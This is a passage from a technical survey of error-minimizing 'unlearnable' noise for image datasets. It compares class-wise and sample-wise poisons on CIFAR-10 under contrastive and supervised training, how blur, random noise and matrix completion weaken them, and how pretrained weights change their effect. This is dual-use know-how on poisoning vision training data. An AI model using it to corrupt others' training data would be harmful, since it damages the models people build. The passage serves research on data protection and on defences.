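over all pairs of classes. Here σᵢ is the average distance of class i's patterns from their centre, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the centres of classes i and j. Lowering this ratio pulls the patterns of a class together and pushes different classes apart. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, with supervised training first and contrastive training second. SimSiam, like BYOL, only matches views.

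| Method | Contrastive noise only | With the class term |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 92.86 / 47.78 | 10.67 / 52.38 |
| MoCo | 92.62 / 44.24 | 10.06 / 63.38 |
| SimSiam | 93.50 / 30.43 | 10.03 / 35.57 |

The class term makes the noise effective against supervised training but weakens it against contrastive training by about 5 points with SimCLR and SimSiam and 19 with MoCo.

It also makes the patterns interchangeable within a class. When Ren and colleagues shuffled the patterns within each class before supervised training, accuracy with the SimCLR version only fell from 10.67% to 10.16%. With ordinary error-minimizing noise, it rose from 15.88% to 30.74%. So a sample-wise error-minimizing pattern keeps much, but not all, of its effect on another image of the same class.

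### Countermeasures and partly poisoned data

Class-wise noise is more fragile than sample-wise noise in contrastive training. He and colleagues tested several changes to SimCLR training on CIFAR-10 and obtained the following accuracies, in per cent.

| Countermeasure | Sample-wise | Class-wise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 68.9 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 8/255 | 54.1 | 90.3 |
| Slight blur (3 by 3 pixels) | 47.8 | 87.9 |
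| Cutout | 47.7 | 75.0 |
| Adversarial training | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| Matrix completion | 85.6 | 88.2 |

Adding faint random noise to the images or blurring them slightly removes nearly all the effect of class-wise noise, but does little against sample-wise noise. A chessboard pattern alternates between neighbouring pixels, so blurring should cancel much of it. Matrix completion works against both forms. The trainer randomly deletes a quarter of the pixels and estimates them from the overall structure of the image.

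The two forms of noise also differ in effect when some of the data is clean. A SimCLR network trained on a clean tenth of CIFAR-10 reached 70.6% accuracy. Adding the other 90% with class-wise noise raised this to 76.5%, but adding it with sample-wise noise lowered it to 59.1%. When half the data was clean, adding the other half with sample-wise noise lowered accuracy slightly, from 85.2% to 83.7%.

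### Pretrained starting weights

Many people start from a network already trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet. Such a network can recognise many features of photographs before training on poisoned ones, so it has less need for a shortcut. Two papers from 2026 study this case, but neither compares class-wise and sample-wise noise from the same algorithm.

*When Priors Backfire* trains a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10, starting from either random or ImageNet weights. The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent.

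| Noise | Form | Random weights | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 84.10 |
| Error-minimizing | not stated | 16.42 | 61.82 |
| Synthetic | class-conditional | 13.54 | 54.20 |
| Robust error-minimizing | sample-wise | 15.18 | 74.46 |
| Ren and colleagues' noise | sample-wise with a common part | 10.67 | 82.72 |
| The paper's own method | class-wise | 10.18 | 14.40 |

The error-minimizing noise may be class-wise, since the results with random weights match Huang and colleagues' class-wise results on all four networks tested. The older methods lose most of their effect with ImageNet weights. The low learning rate of 0.001 may explain part of this, because Zhu, Yu and Gao found that low rates weaken poisons even without pretraining. But accuracy also fell step by step as the researchers replaced pretrained layers with random ones, so the weights themselves seem to matter.

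The paper's own method makes each class pattern strong enough to override a picture the network already recognises. For example, the poisoner first trains a pretrained source model on frog pictures with the frog pattern, labelled "frog". They then add the truck pattern to frog pictures and adjust the pattern until the model classifies them as "truck". A generator produces noise for individual images, and the poisoner averages it within each class. The researchers did not test the noise without averaging, so it is unclear whether the class-wise form contributes to the result.

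*Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* also freezes some of the pretrained layers. Freezing the first layers raises accuracy with error-minimizing noise from 18.47% to 65.19%. The paper's explanation is that early layers respond mainly to the broad structure of natural images and filter out the noise. Its own method, which computes a separate pattern for each image, keeps accuracy at 32.96%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 14.40% above, because in that case the trainer could adjust every layer.

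Freezing a network's early layers is especially damaging to autoregressive noise. Accuracy was 79.27% when the first two blocks of layers were frozen, but only 12.41% when the last two were. A network probably cannot learn the small filters that detect this noise when its early layers are frozen.
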